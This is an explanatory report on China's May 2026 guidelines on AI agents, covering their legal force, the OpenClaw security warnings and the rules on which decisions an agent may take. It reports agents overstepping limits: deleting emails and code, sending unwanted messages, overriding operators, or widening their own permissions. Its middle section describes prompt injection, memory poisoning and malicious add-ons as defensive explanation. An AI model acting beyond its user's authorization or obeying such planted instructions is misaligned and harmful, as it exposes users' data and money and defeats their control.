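# China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

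## What the guidelines are and what legal force they have

The *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* ("the guidelines") are a Chinese government policy on AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks for their users. Three central bodies issued them jointly on 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The guidelines contain 38 items. They call for limits on what agents may decide and do, with closer oversight in sensitive sectors, and promote the use of agents in 19 fields, from manufacturing to the courts.

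The guidelines are policy, not law. They contain no fines and no effective date, although some English-language websites describe them as a regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), a briefing published three days after the guidelines, classed them as high-level opinions that prepare for a dedicated framework. China has no general AI law either. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

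### What counts as an agent

The guidelines' first sentence defines agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as worded in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full English translation.

Paying an electricity bill shows what the five parts mean. A chatbot can explain which app to open and which button to press, but the customer has to make the payment. An agent on the customer's phone opens the utility's app and reads the amount due (perception). It retrieves the bank card that paid last month's bill (memory). If the sum has doubled, it may hold the payment (decision-making) and ask the customer whether to go ahead (interaction). Then it pays (execution). A chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own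 mistake and send the money.

Much of the underlying technology is the same. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering describes an agent as a large language model joined in a loop to memory, planning and the ability to use software tools. His description appears in *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026), a Korean-language report on agents in industry by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

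The definition has no threshold for capability, autonomy or number of users, so it covers a wide range of systems. Phone assistants fit it, as do the warehouse agents at a Nanjing plant of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which plan overnight where to put stock for the next day's orders. A ZTE vice-president told Xinhua that this had cut the distance covered in picking goods from more than 400 kilometres a month to 160.

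The Chinese term for "AI agent" took time to settle. The *Lexicon* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, found both 智能体 ("intelligent entity") and 智能代理 ("intelligent agent") in official publications and journal articles, sometimes with the English word added for clarity. The three bodies that issued the guidelines chose 智能体.

### Who issued the guidelines, and why

Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) describes the issuers as the country's cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators. The CAC polices online content and the handling of personal data, and companies register certain algorithms and AI services with it. The NDRC drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments. Its office for screening foreign investment for security risks had recently blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a developer of general-purpose agents,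 and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets that decision as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. MIIT regulates industry, telecoms and devices, and must approve phones before they can be sold for use on Chinese networks.

Promoting industry is a large part of the NDRC's and MIIT's work, which helps to explain why the guidelines promote the spread of agents as much as they restrain them. The text does little to divide the work among the three bodies. Its closing part makes all three responsible for coordination, and only item 11, on oversight by sector, singles out the cyberspace authorities, who are to work with the relevant sector regulators.

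An unnamed official at the Cyberspace Administration of China explained the reasons for the guidelines on the day they were issued, in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official said that phone assistants, device-based assistants and cloud-based agents were spreading fast and making daily life and work much easier. But agents also have high autonomy and extensive permissions, which the official said could lead to privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and loss of behavioural control.

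The bill-paying agent could cause all three. It has to read the screen and use a payment credential, so a security flaw can expose both. It could spend money on something the customer never approved; the official's phrase, 越权操作, means operating beyond one's authority. Over many steps, its behavior could also drift from what the customer or the developer intended, with nobody able to stop it in time. The official cited no incident and named no product, though OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had set off a craze in China early in the year.

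The official also gave a growth-related reason for the guidelines, saying they help carry out the AI Plus Opinions, the August 2025 policy of the State Council (China's cabinet) for spreading AI through the economy. That policy aims for more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Asked about next steps, the official promised supporting policies, coordination among agencies, monitoring and periodic adjustment, but set no deadline for companies.

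### Structure and principles

The guidelines have six parts. The first and last have no numbered items.

| Part | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I. Basic principles | none | Four principles for developing and governing agents |
| II. Foundations for development | 1–4 | Basic research (1), developers' tools (2), technical standards (3), an "intelligent internet" in which agents have digital identities (4) |
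| III. Security baselines | 5–14 | Rules and ethics (5), who decides what (6), controls on behaviour (7), built-in security (8), supply chain (9), risks arising from use (10), tiered governance (11), testing and certification services (12), industry self-discipline (13), credit evaluation of firms (14) |
| IV. Applications | 15–33 | Research and R&D (15–16); manufacturing, energy, transport, farming, finance (17–21); devices, culture and tourism, commercial services (22–24); education, healthcare, employment, information services (25–28); government services, courts, public safety, cities, tendering (29–33) |
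| V. Innovation ecosystem | 34–38 | Open source (34), industry alliances (35), agent stores and matchmaking with buyers (36), pilot programmes (37), overseas markets (38) |
| VI. Safeguards | none | Coordination by the three bodies, evaluation indicators, monitoring and adjustment |

Half of the items list uses for agents. Ten deal with security and governance, and several of those call for research or new services more than for restrictions.

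The first of the four principles is safety and controllability, under which agents should be safe, reliable and trustworthy as a minimum condition at every stage from research to marketing. Another is standardized and orderly development, under a system of governance that fits existing law, relies partly on industry self-regulation, and has clear "bottom lines and red lines". The other two are that innovation should drive development, through work on key technologies and an open ecosystem, and that practical applications should drive it too, starting with the easy ones and moving step by step to the hard ones.

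The guidelines largely leave those red lines undefined. Some items name harms to prevent, such as online fraud or emotional dependence among minors and the elderly, but none prohibits a particular kind of agent.

English translations can make the principles look more like legal commands than they are. Geopolitechs translates one as "efforts shall adhere to the principle of safety and controllability", while the newsletter Sinocism has "we will adhere to safety and controllability". The Chinese, 坚持安全可控, means roughly "adhere to safety and controllability", with no subject and no word for "shall". Chinese policy documents often use this form, which leaves open who has to do what. Many of the items, whose main verbs are "explore", "encourage", "support" and "promote", also leave this open.

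### Which Chinese documents can bind a company

The word "opinions" in the full title suggests that the guidelines are what Chinese lawyers call a regulatory document. Laws come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. Below them are administrative regulations, which the State Council makes, and departmental rules, which ministries and commissions make. Departmental rules usually have "measures" or "provisions" in their titles. A document with "opinions", "notice" or "circular" in its title is normally a regulatory document, as the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) explains. A signed order is a better test than the title. If neither the Premier nor the head of a department signed an order promulgating the text, it should be a regulatory document and should not have the force of law.

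The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) limits what ministries can demand. A ministry can adopt a departmental rule only at a ministerial meeting, and the head of the ministry must sign it. Even then, the rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies unless it has grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order (Article 91).

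The National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021) governs fines. A law may create any type of administrative penalty, and an administrative regulation may create any type except those that restrict personal freedom. A departmental rule may specify the details of penalties that higher legislation already provides for. Where no such legislation exists, the rule may create only lesser penalties, such as warnings and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. Local legislatures and governments have similar limited powers. Article 16 bars every other kind of document from creating a penalty, and under Article 38 a penalty without a legal basis is invalid.

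Technical standards are a separate category. Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must comply with mandatory standards, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Only national standards can be mandatory. *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from the European standards office SESEC, describes all the others as voluntary.

| Instrument | Issuer | Can it bind a company? | Can it create a fine? |
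|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Yes |
| Departmental rule ("measures", "provisions") | Ministries and commissions | Yes, on grounds found in higher legislation | Within limits |
| Regulatory document ("opinions", "notices") | Any government authority | It can apply existing duties but not add new ones | No |
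| Mandatory national standard | Central government | Yes | No; the fine comes from legislation that requires compliance |
| Recommended standard | Central or local government, industry bodies | No, unless a law or contract refers to it | No |

The guidelines belong in the fourth row, so they could not set fines, and they contain none. Item 14 comes closest to setting a penalty. It asks industry organizations to set up voluntary credit evaluation and provides for "lawful disciplinary actions" against abuses such as false advertising, but it lists no sanctions. Item 11 mentions filing (registering a product with a regulator), testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but authorities are to impose them "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". A regulator that wanted to order a recall would therefore need authority from another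 legal source.

The three bodies could have issued a binding joint rule, which the Legislation Law allows departments with overlapping responsibilities to make. They had done so four weeks before the guidelines, on 10 April 2026, when they joined the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation in publishing the personified-interaction measures, binding rules on AI services that imitate human personality (Latham & Watkins, *China introduces rules for AI companion*). Their reason for issuing only opinions on agents has to be inferred. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whose comments appear in China Policy, points out that agent products are changing rapidly, and expects narrow legislation on typical risks, with policy documents and later laws settling the common legal questions.

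The guidelines still have practical force, because the Chinese government and public generally treat regulatory documents as binding. Officials issue enormous numbers of these documents, often called "red-headed documents" after their red letterhead. Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, described in *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) how agencies used them to impose fees and certification requirements without following the procedures for formal rules. In 2018 the State Council prohibited agencies from using them to create licences, penalties or new obligations without legal authority. A company can ask a court to review a regulatory document, but only while suing over a government action that relied on it.

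The guidelines probably affect officials and organizations close to the state most directly. Wang sees their audience as governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the large platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and rollout. A small developer might first encounter the guidelines in a hospital's tender conditions or an app store's terms, which can bind it by contract even though the guidelines themselves are not legally binding. A ministry might also turn an item in the guidelines into a departmental rule or a mandatory standard, which would have legal force of its own.

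### The 15 July error

In July 2026 several websites reported that the guidelines had just come into force. Enterprise DNA's *China Just Created the World's First AI Agent Rulebook* (2026) gave the date as 15 July and called the text a regulation. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (2026) described the guidelines as one of "two binding regulations" that China activated that day.

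The date is right for the other one, the personified-interaction measures, which Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists as entering into force on 15 July 2026. The guidelines give no effective date, either in the 38 items or in the closing part, where Chinese drafters usually put one. Neither does the summary on the central government's website, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). If the guidelines have an effective date, it is the day of issue, 8 May.

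The most likely explanation is that writers who covered the two texts together applied one text's date to both. Some legal commentary made this mistake easy. In *China's new AI rules*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, Zhao presented the agent guidelines, the personified-interaction measures and a set of ethics guidelines as three developments that made July 2026 a milestone. Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* (2026) also places all three in that month.

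Two announcements in China may have added to the confusion. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that Doubao and Qwen, the AI assistants of ByteDance and Alibaba, would shut down their personalized "AI agents" on 15 July. Doubao's stated reason was a product adjustment, while analysts pointed to the personified-interaction measures. Some users objected that they were losing long-term companions, which suggests that these "agents" were mostly customized chat characters rather than software that pays bills or moves stock.

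The reports that gave the wrong date also described duties that the guidelines do not impose. Nair writes that developers "must categorize" an agent's actions by who may decide on them, but item 6, the source of those categories, does not mention developers or say who should draw the boundaries. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reported that agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public safety now face compulsory filing, testing and recalls. The report seems to combine two provisions. The four sectors come from item 3, in which the three bodies support the writing of mandatory standards. The filing, testing and recalls come from item 11, which refers only to "sensitive sectors and key industries" without naming any.

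## Open-source agents and the security risks behind the guidelines

In the months before the guidelines came out, Chinese agencies issued a series of warnings about one agent, OpenClaw. It is open-source software, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. People can install it for free, and no company is responsible for what it does on their computers. Items 8 and 9 of the guidelines, on built-in security and supply-chain security, touch on nearly every weakness the warnings described.

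Neither item names OpenClaw, and official concern about agents predates the craze for it. In September 2025 a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security published a white paper on the subject with China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group and several universities, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). But by May 2026 OpenClaw was the agent people in China had heard of, and Xinhua illustrated its report on the guidelines with a photograph of a phone running it.

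### What OpenClaw does and what it needs

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the software as Clawdbot in November 2025, then renamed it Moltbot and later OpenClaw. It contains no AI model of its own. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, describes it as a "harness" for a model that the user picks from an AI company. OpenClaw adds instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done. It usually runs on the user's own computer and receives commands through a messaging app.

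On 11 March 2026, a content director named Wang tried OpenClaw on his way home from work, asking it to find a way to make money from articles on WeChat, China's main messaging app. When he got home, a row of research tabs was open on his monitor and a ten-page manual was ready, he told Nikkei Asia in an article that KrASIA republished as *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*.

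A risk analysis on a Chinese college's website, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, lists the extensive access OpenClaw needs for its full range of functions: top-level rights over files, passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another's services), the browser's history and cookies, and every folder on the machine. Cookies keep a user logged in to websites, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. OpenClaw can also run system commands and add extensions to itself.

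### Who promoted it

By 5 February 2026 OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week, according to a blog post by Steinberger cited by CGTN (2026). CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* (2026) reports nearly 290,000 stars on 9 March. These figures are worldwide, and a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation. In China, the Ministry of Public Security's information security centre counted about 23,000 copies reachable over the internet on 13 March. That count excludes copies that their owners had properly closed off, so the number of users was probably higher.

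Chinese users called running the agent "raising a lobster", after its red logo. One Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. Gordon reports that other engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) for a home visit and would also remove the software for a fee.

Cloud companies had a commercial reason to help, because OpenClaw is free but the model behind it usually is not, and an agent that works all day uses a lot of computing. By early February, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers to run it on. AI developers followed with their own versions, such as MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw. Tencent released a desktop version and put another inside WeChat, where users could manage their email and files by chatting, according to Global Voices' *China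 catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

Local governments competed to attract developers. Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan on 7 March that offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for projects and up to 10 million yuan in seed funding. Two days later, the high-tech zone in Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan (Caixin Global, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts that had issued such drafts within a week, with nearly identical measures and a maximum of 20 million yuan per recipient. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the moves were "simply following the trend". A year earlier, her government had frantically promoted the Chinese model DeepSeek, which it now hardly used.

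The central government had no common policy at this point. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* judged that the government was tacitly allowing the local experiments while worrying about security.

Enthusiasm among ordinary users faded quickly. Global Voices found that within a month, many people without technical training had decided that a local agent took too much time, skill and money. Some had received unexpectedly high bills because the agent kept calling a paid model when they were not using it. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records these losses from Chinese press reports.

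### The official warnings

The first warning came on 5 February from the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a platform that MIIT runs to collect reports of security flaws. CGTN reported that the NVDB considered OpenClaw vulnerable to attacks and data leaks when left on its default settings or configured carelessly. The NVDB told organizations to check whether their copies were reachable from the internet and to tighten permissions and logins.

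A month later, on 10 March, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT) issued an alert about OpenClaw, which the large cloud platforms were by then offering to install in one click. CNCERT belongs to the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). The alert called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", in China Daily's translation (2026). It covered malicious instructions in web pages, harmful add-ons and publicly known flaws. It also warned that the agent could misread a command and delete emails or production data, as quoted in Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026).

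On 11 March the NVDB published more practical advice, which it had drawn up with agent providers and security companies. The NVDB's "six dos and six don'ts" tell users to:

- install the latest official version, and no third-party copies;
- keep the agent off the open internet;
- grant only the permissions a task needs, and never run the agent from an administrator account;
- read the code of an add-on before installing it;
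- avoid unknown websites, links and documents;
- patch regularly and leave detailed logging switched on.

The NVDB also covered the use of agents in offices, software development, personal assistance and financial trading. It warned that a trading agent without an emergency stop could, in an extreme case, keep placing orders uncontrollably. It asked for human review and a second confirmation of key operations.

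On 12 March, the news site Huanqiu carried a separate notice for factories, *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), from a national research centre for industrial information security. The centre warned that an agent on a plant operator's workstation could ignore the operator's valid commands and send wrong ones, which could stop a production line or wreck equipment. It told companies never to connect OpenClaw directly to an industrial control network.

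The Ministry of Public Security's centre followed on 13 March with a warning that remote access to OpenClaw required no login and that the software might store keys and chat records as plain text (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued a joint safety guide with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

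These public notices advised users but did not ban the software. State employees may have faced stricter limits. Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not even have it on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. The report, printed in The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), attributes all of this to unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026). Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore go further than the evidence.

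Shenzhen's administration was meanwhile running a "Government Lobster". A man named Xiao, whose company supplies such "digital employees", told Shenzhen Government Online that the Lobster ran inside the government's external network and relied on the security of the existing government cloud. This does not contradict the reported notices, which were about employees installing the software on office devices themselves.

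### How such agents fail

The best-known weakness is prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably tell which to follow. For example, an agent that pays household bills might open an email that looks like one from the electricity company, and a line the customer never notices could instruct the agent to send the customer's bank details to a stranger. CNCERT describes a version in which the instruction is in a web page and the agent leaks information after reading it (The Hacker News, 2026). Gordon reports real cases in which people have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

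If an attacker gets false information into an agent's memory, the agent may act on it days later, in a task unrelated to the original page. The NVDB lists wrong trades as one possible result.

Add-ons are a more traditional danger. OpenClaw's users can download "skills", packages that teach the agent a new task, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. CNCERT said several add-ons were malicious or suspect and could steal keys or give criminals control of the computer. The software itself may also be counterfeit. The Thai emergency team's *OpenClaw* (2026) notes that criminals impersonated the project while it was still called Moltbot. A Chinese university's notice to its staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, also warns that the paid installers could copy the owner's keys or leave a hidden program behind when they set up the agent.

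Another risk is exposed instances, which are copies of the agent that anyone on the internet can contact. According to the university notice, older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, rather than only from the computer they ran on. If an exposed copy requires no login, an outsider who finds it can give it orders much as the owner would. The intruder can also read any keys stored as plain text and use them to access the owner's other accounts.

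Excessive permissions can do harm even without an attacker. One user reported that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and other agents have deleted emails and code libraries. According to the university notice, such mistakes are especially noticeable with small or outdated models. OpenClaw users choose the model themselves, and smaller models tend to be cheaper.

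These weaknesses are also more dangerous in combination. Bloomberg quotes a researcher who called one combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. A malicious instruction can lead an agent with all three to send private data out. Removing any one of them prevents that attack, but an assistant that handles someone's email needs all three.

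### What the counts measure

Several organizations tried to count exposed copies and known vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the code that an attacker might use. The table gives their figures. The last two rows come from two undated versions of *openclaw*, an online list of entries in the international CVE catalogue of published flaws.

| Date (2026) | Finding | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
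| February | More than 135,000 exposed copies worldwide | SecurityScorecard, cited in the college analysis | Copies detectable on the public internet |
| 13 March | More than 200,000 worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China | Ministry of Public Security's centre, in Zhao | "Monitoring data" |
| Undated | More than 340,000 worldwide | University notice | Public security monitoring data |
| 28 February | At least 110 vulnerabilities | College analysis | Disclosed flaws, three with public demonstration code |
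| 12 March | More than 80 vulnerabilities | Industrial security centre, in Huanqiu | Publicly known flaws |
| Undated | 338 vulnerability records | *openclaw* | CVE entries |
| Undated | 581 vulnerability records | *openclaw* | CVE entries |

The exposure figures count agent installations that could be reached from the internet. They don't show how many were insecure or had been broken into. They also don't establish a reliable trend, because the organizations may have searched in different ways. The vulnerability counts clearly differ in method, because the total could not have fallen from 110 to 80 in two weeks.

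A vulnerability record is also less alarming than it sounds. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32024* (2026), published on 19 March, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw follows links between files. The entry lists no known exploitation and links to the project's security notice and two patches. The catalogue keeps such entries after the flaws are fixed, so the total only grows, and part of that growth depends on how many people were looking for flaws. For an individual user, the count matters mainly as a reason to update, because a copy installed at a street event in March and never updated would still contain every flaw found since.

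There is less evidence of actual damage in China. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that CNCERT said improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) mentions data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud, but an AI system wrote that summary from news reports, so it adds little independent support.

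### What items 8 and 9 ask for

Item 8 covers security inside the agent. It calls for research into data security, the protection of personal information, encryption, attack detection, permission management and controls on behaviour. The aim is to guard against data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, system vulnerabilities and loss of control. It also proposes work on security tests for agents and, eventually, a system for evaluating them.

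Item 9 covers what an agent depends on. It calls for security standards that span an agent's whole life, from development to maintenance, and for stricter management of its connections to the model it uses, the outside services it calls and the extensions it installs. Companies and authorities would share information about supply-chain threats and publish alerts promptly. This is arguably the more important of the two items for a harness like OpenClaw, which relies on another company's model and on skills written by strangers.

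Neither item says which measure belongs to which failure, but most of the pairs are easy to work out.

| Failure | Measure in item 8 | Measure in item 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Attack detection, behaviour controls | Management of calls to outside services |
| False information in memory | Protection against data poisoning | None specific |
| Malicious add-ons | Attack detection | Management of extensions, shared warnings |
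| Exposed copies | Security testing | Standards for deployment |
| Keys stored as plain text | Encryption, protection of personal information | Standards for development |
| Excessive permissions | Permission management | Standards for deployment and use |
| Unpatched flaws | Protection against system vulnerabilities | Standards for maintenance, risk alerts |
| Unsuitable or untrustworthy model | Security evaluation | Management of model access |

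Some of the measures can achieve more than others. Encrypting keys, requiring a login and closing off a network connection are ordinary engineering, and a developer could make all three the default. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because an agent has to use what it reads to be useful. Attack detection will miss some hidden instructions, so permission management is the more dependable protection. An agent without permission to send money cannot be tricked into sending it. Item 6 covers how far an agent's authority should reach.

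New York University's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress* quotes Justin Cappos, a computer scientist there, as saying of agents, "We don’t understand why they do what they do." He added that AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features, which makes it very hard for security researchers to keep up.

Both items are also much vaguer than the earlier advice. Item 8 calls for research into permission management, whereas the NVDB had told users in March never to run OpenClaw from an administrator account. This is partly because the NVDB was dealing with one program, while the guidelines set out work for a whole industry over several years. Some of that work had already begun. In October 2025 the China Software Industry Association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), a voluntary standard of the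 general kind that item 9 calls for.

The NVDB also kept issuing risk alerts after May. On 8 July it warned about Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic. It alleged that some versions contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related data to Anthropic without their consent, and it advised users to uninstall the program or upgrade to a version without that code, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Anthropic defended the feature as a security necessity, according to Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blocks users in China, but some reach the tool through VPNs or resellers. The NVDB could still issue the alert because a warning needs no cooperation from the developer.

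### What is left to the user

Most of the measures in items 8 and 9 need an organization to carry them out. A cloud company that hosts OpenClaw can require a login, install patches overnight and remove a bad add-on from every customer's copy. Under the joint guide of 22 March, such companies should assess the security of their services, strengthen basic server protection and protect their supply chains.

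People who download the original software have no such company, so they choose the model, set the permissions, judge the add-ons and install the updates themselves, and they bear the consequences of any mistakes. Deployment standards and alerts help only if these users receive and read them. The authorities can press a cloud provider to change a dangerous setting, but they can hardly inspect thousands of home computers.

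Official advice to individuals is hard to follow. The joint guide tells them to put OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated part of the system, to keep it off their work computer, and to store no sensitive personal data in it. Following this advice would prevent much of the harm, but it would also make OpenClaw much less useful as a personal assistant, which is supposed to handle its owner's mail and appointments. The NVDB's advice to read an add-on's code before installing it is sound for programmers, but it was probably of little use to the retirees who queued at Tencent.

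Chinese versions of the agent use Chinese models and process data on domestic servers or on the user's own machine, which Nikkei Asia expected to settle many of Beijing's concerns about data security. But these models can still follow instructions hidden in a web page, and they can misinterpret commands as easily as foreign models can.

Defenders of open-source agents can argue that OpenClaw is blamed for problems all agents share. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, supports this point, though it is mainly a warning. It finds that unintended actions, data theft and unchecked components affect every such system, and that OpenClaw's broad permissions and lasting memory amplify these risks without creating new kinds. The NVDB's warning about Claude Code also suggests that a company's backing does not guarantee that an agent can be trusted.

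Openness also has advantages. Outsiders can examine the code, report a flaw and check the repair, as happened with the file-link flaw in March. Users can switch to another model if one company raises its prices or loses access to a market, and they can keep their files on their own machines. Singapore's government takes a middle position. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), dated 28 May, describes both the "real productivity benefits" and the serious risks of such agents, and refers readers to an official case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly.

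These arguments are strongest for companies whose engineers can use the freedom open code gives them. Jan Wuppermann of the technology company NTT Data told Gordon that even these companies often don't measure the costs of security breaches and added complexity, which show up later as extra staff or delays. For people at home, the case for open code depends on whether somebody else makes the default settings safe before they install it. Item 34 of the guidelines supports open-source development, so the three bodies have not treated openness itself as the danger.

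## Which decisions an agent may take and which stay with the user

Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than trying to detect every attack, but someone first has to decide what the agent may do. Item 6 of the guidelines covers that decision. Item 7 covers technical means to keep an agent within its limits and to check afterwards whether it stayed there.

### Item 6, clause by clause

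In Geopolitechs' translation, item 6 is two sentences long. The first calls for clear boundaries between three categories of decision, and for a definition of the permissions they require:

- decisions that only the user may take;
- decisions that the agent may take with the user's authorization;
- decisions that the agent may take on its own.

All of these decisions must comply with laws, regulations, social morality and ethics, even when the user has consented to them. For example, a user who may not buy a train ticket under a false name may not have an agent buy it either.

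The boundary between authorized and autonomous decisions is the hardest to draw, because even an agent that decides on its own acts for its user, and item 6 keeps it within the scope of what the user authorized. An authorized decision probably requires the user to agree to the particular step at the time, while an autonomous one requires only the earlier general instruction. But a developer could also argue that ticking one box in a settings menu authorizes many later payments, and the wording doesn't rule that out.

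The second sentence gives users the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. It does not specify when or how users must be informed, so a message before the action, a message after it or an entry in a hard-to-find log could each count. It is also unclear whether the final say means approving an action, stopping it or undoing it.

The last clause, that agents must not exceed the user's authorization, is the firmest, but it is only as precise as the authorization itself. In the legal commentary *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, Ji (2026) warns that a single general authorization may not match what a particular task involves, which makes disputes hard to settle. Ji therefore wants authorization to be clear and specific, and gives the example of a user who asks for a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou the next morning. Even that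 instruction doesn't mention a price.

A speaker at China's national computer conference in October 2026 proposed stricter rules, according to Li (2026) in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*. An agent may call on tools but not widen its own permissions, use resources but not acquire more by itself, make plans but not rewrite its ultimate goal, and improve itself but not approve the change. The rule about permissions would cover a case that item 6 leaves implicit, in which an agent that gets stuck installs an add-on or logs in to another account to finish the job.

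### Booking a trip within a budget

Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes a user who tells a phone agent to book a flight to Shanghai next week for up to 5,000 yuan. The agent reads the calendar, confirms the user's identity details, compares prices, picks a flight, submits the order, pays, and enters the trip in the calendar. It may later have to change the booking or claim a refund.

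Suppose the destination is Bangkok, so the airline needs a passport. The guidelines contain no worked example, but one possible way to sort the steps is as follows.

| Step | Likely category | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for fares | Agent alone | It costs nothing and is easy to repeat | The agent has to log in to an account or read private messages |
| Sending passport data | Agent with authorization | Nobody can call the data back | The airline already has the passport on file |
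| Paying | Agent with authorization, or alone within the budget | The user set a limit, but the fare may be non-refundable | The size of the payment and the refund terms |
| Cancelling | Agent with authorization | The user may lose the fare or the seat | The airline allows free cancellation for a day |
| Raising the budget | User only | It changes the instruction itself | Nothing obvious |

Only the last row follows directly from item 6, because an agent that raised its own budget would exceed its authorization.

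The passport step is also subject to privacy law. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies that Chinese law requires them to notify people and obtain explicit consent before processing their personal information. The firm also warns of "silent collection" by agents that work from screenshots. Such an agent could capture the passport number while checking whether the airline had it on file, and the user would see no sign of this in the result.

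One developer might require the user to enter a password before the agent pays. Another might show the final price and ask the user to approve it, and a third might let the agent pay up to 5,000 yuan without asking. All three could plausibly claim to follow item 6. The developers would also have to decide what the budget covers. If the ticket costs 4,900 yuan and a suitcase adds 300, the agent has stayed within a 5,000-yuan limit only if the limit excludes the suitcase.

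Cancelling can do harm even though it undoes an earlier step. An agent that finds a cheaper flight and cancels the first one may forfeit the whole fare, and even with a full refund, the old seat may be gone or cost more.

Huxiu expects authorizations to become data that software can check. For this trip, the record would name the user, the agent and the task. It would set the budget at 5,000 yuan, allow payment, prohibit signing contracts and expire on Friday. The user could revoke it at any time, and the agent could pass the task on through at most two further links.

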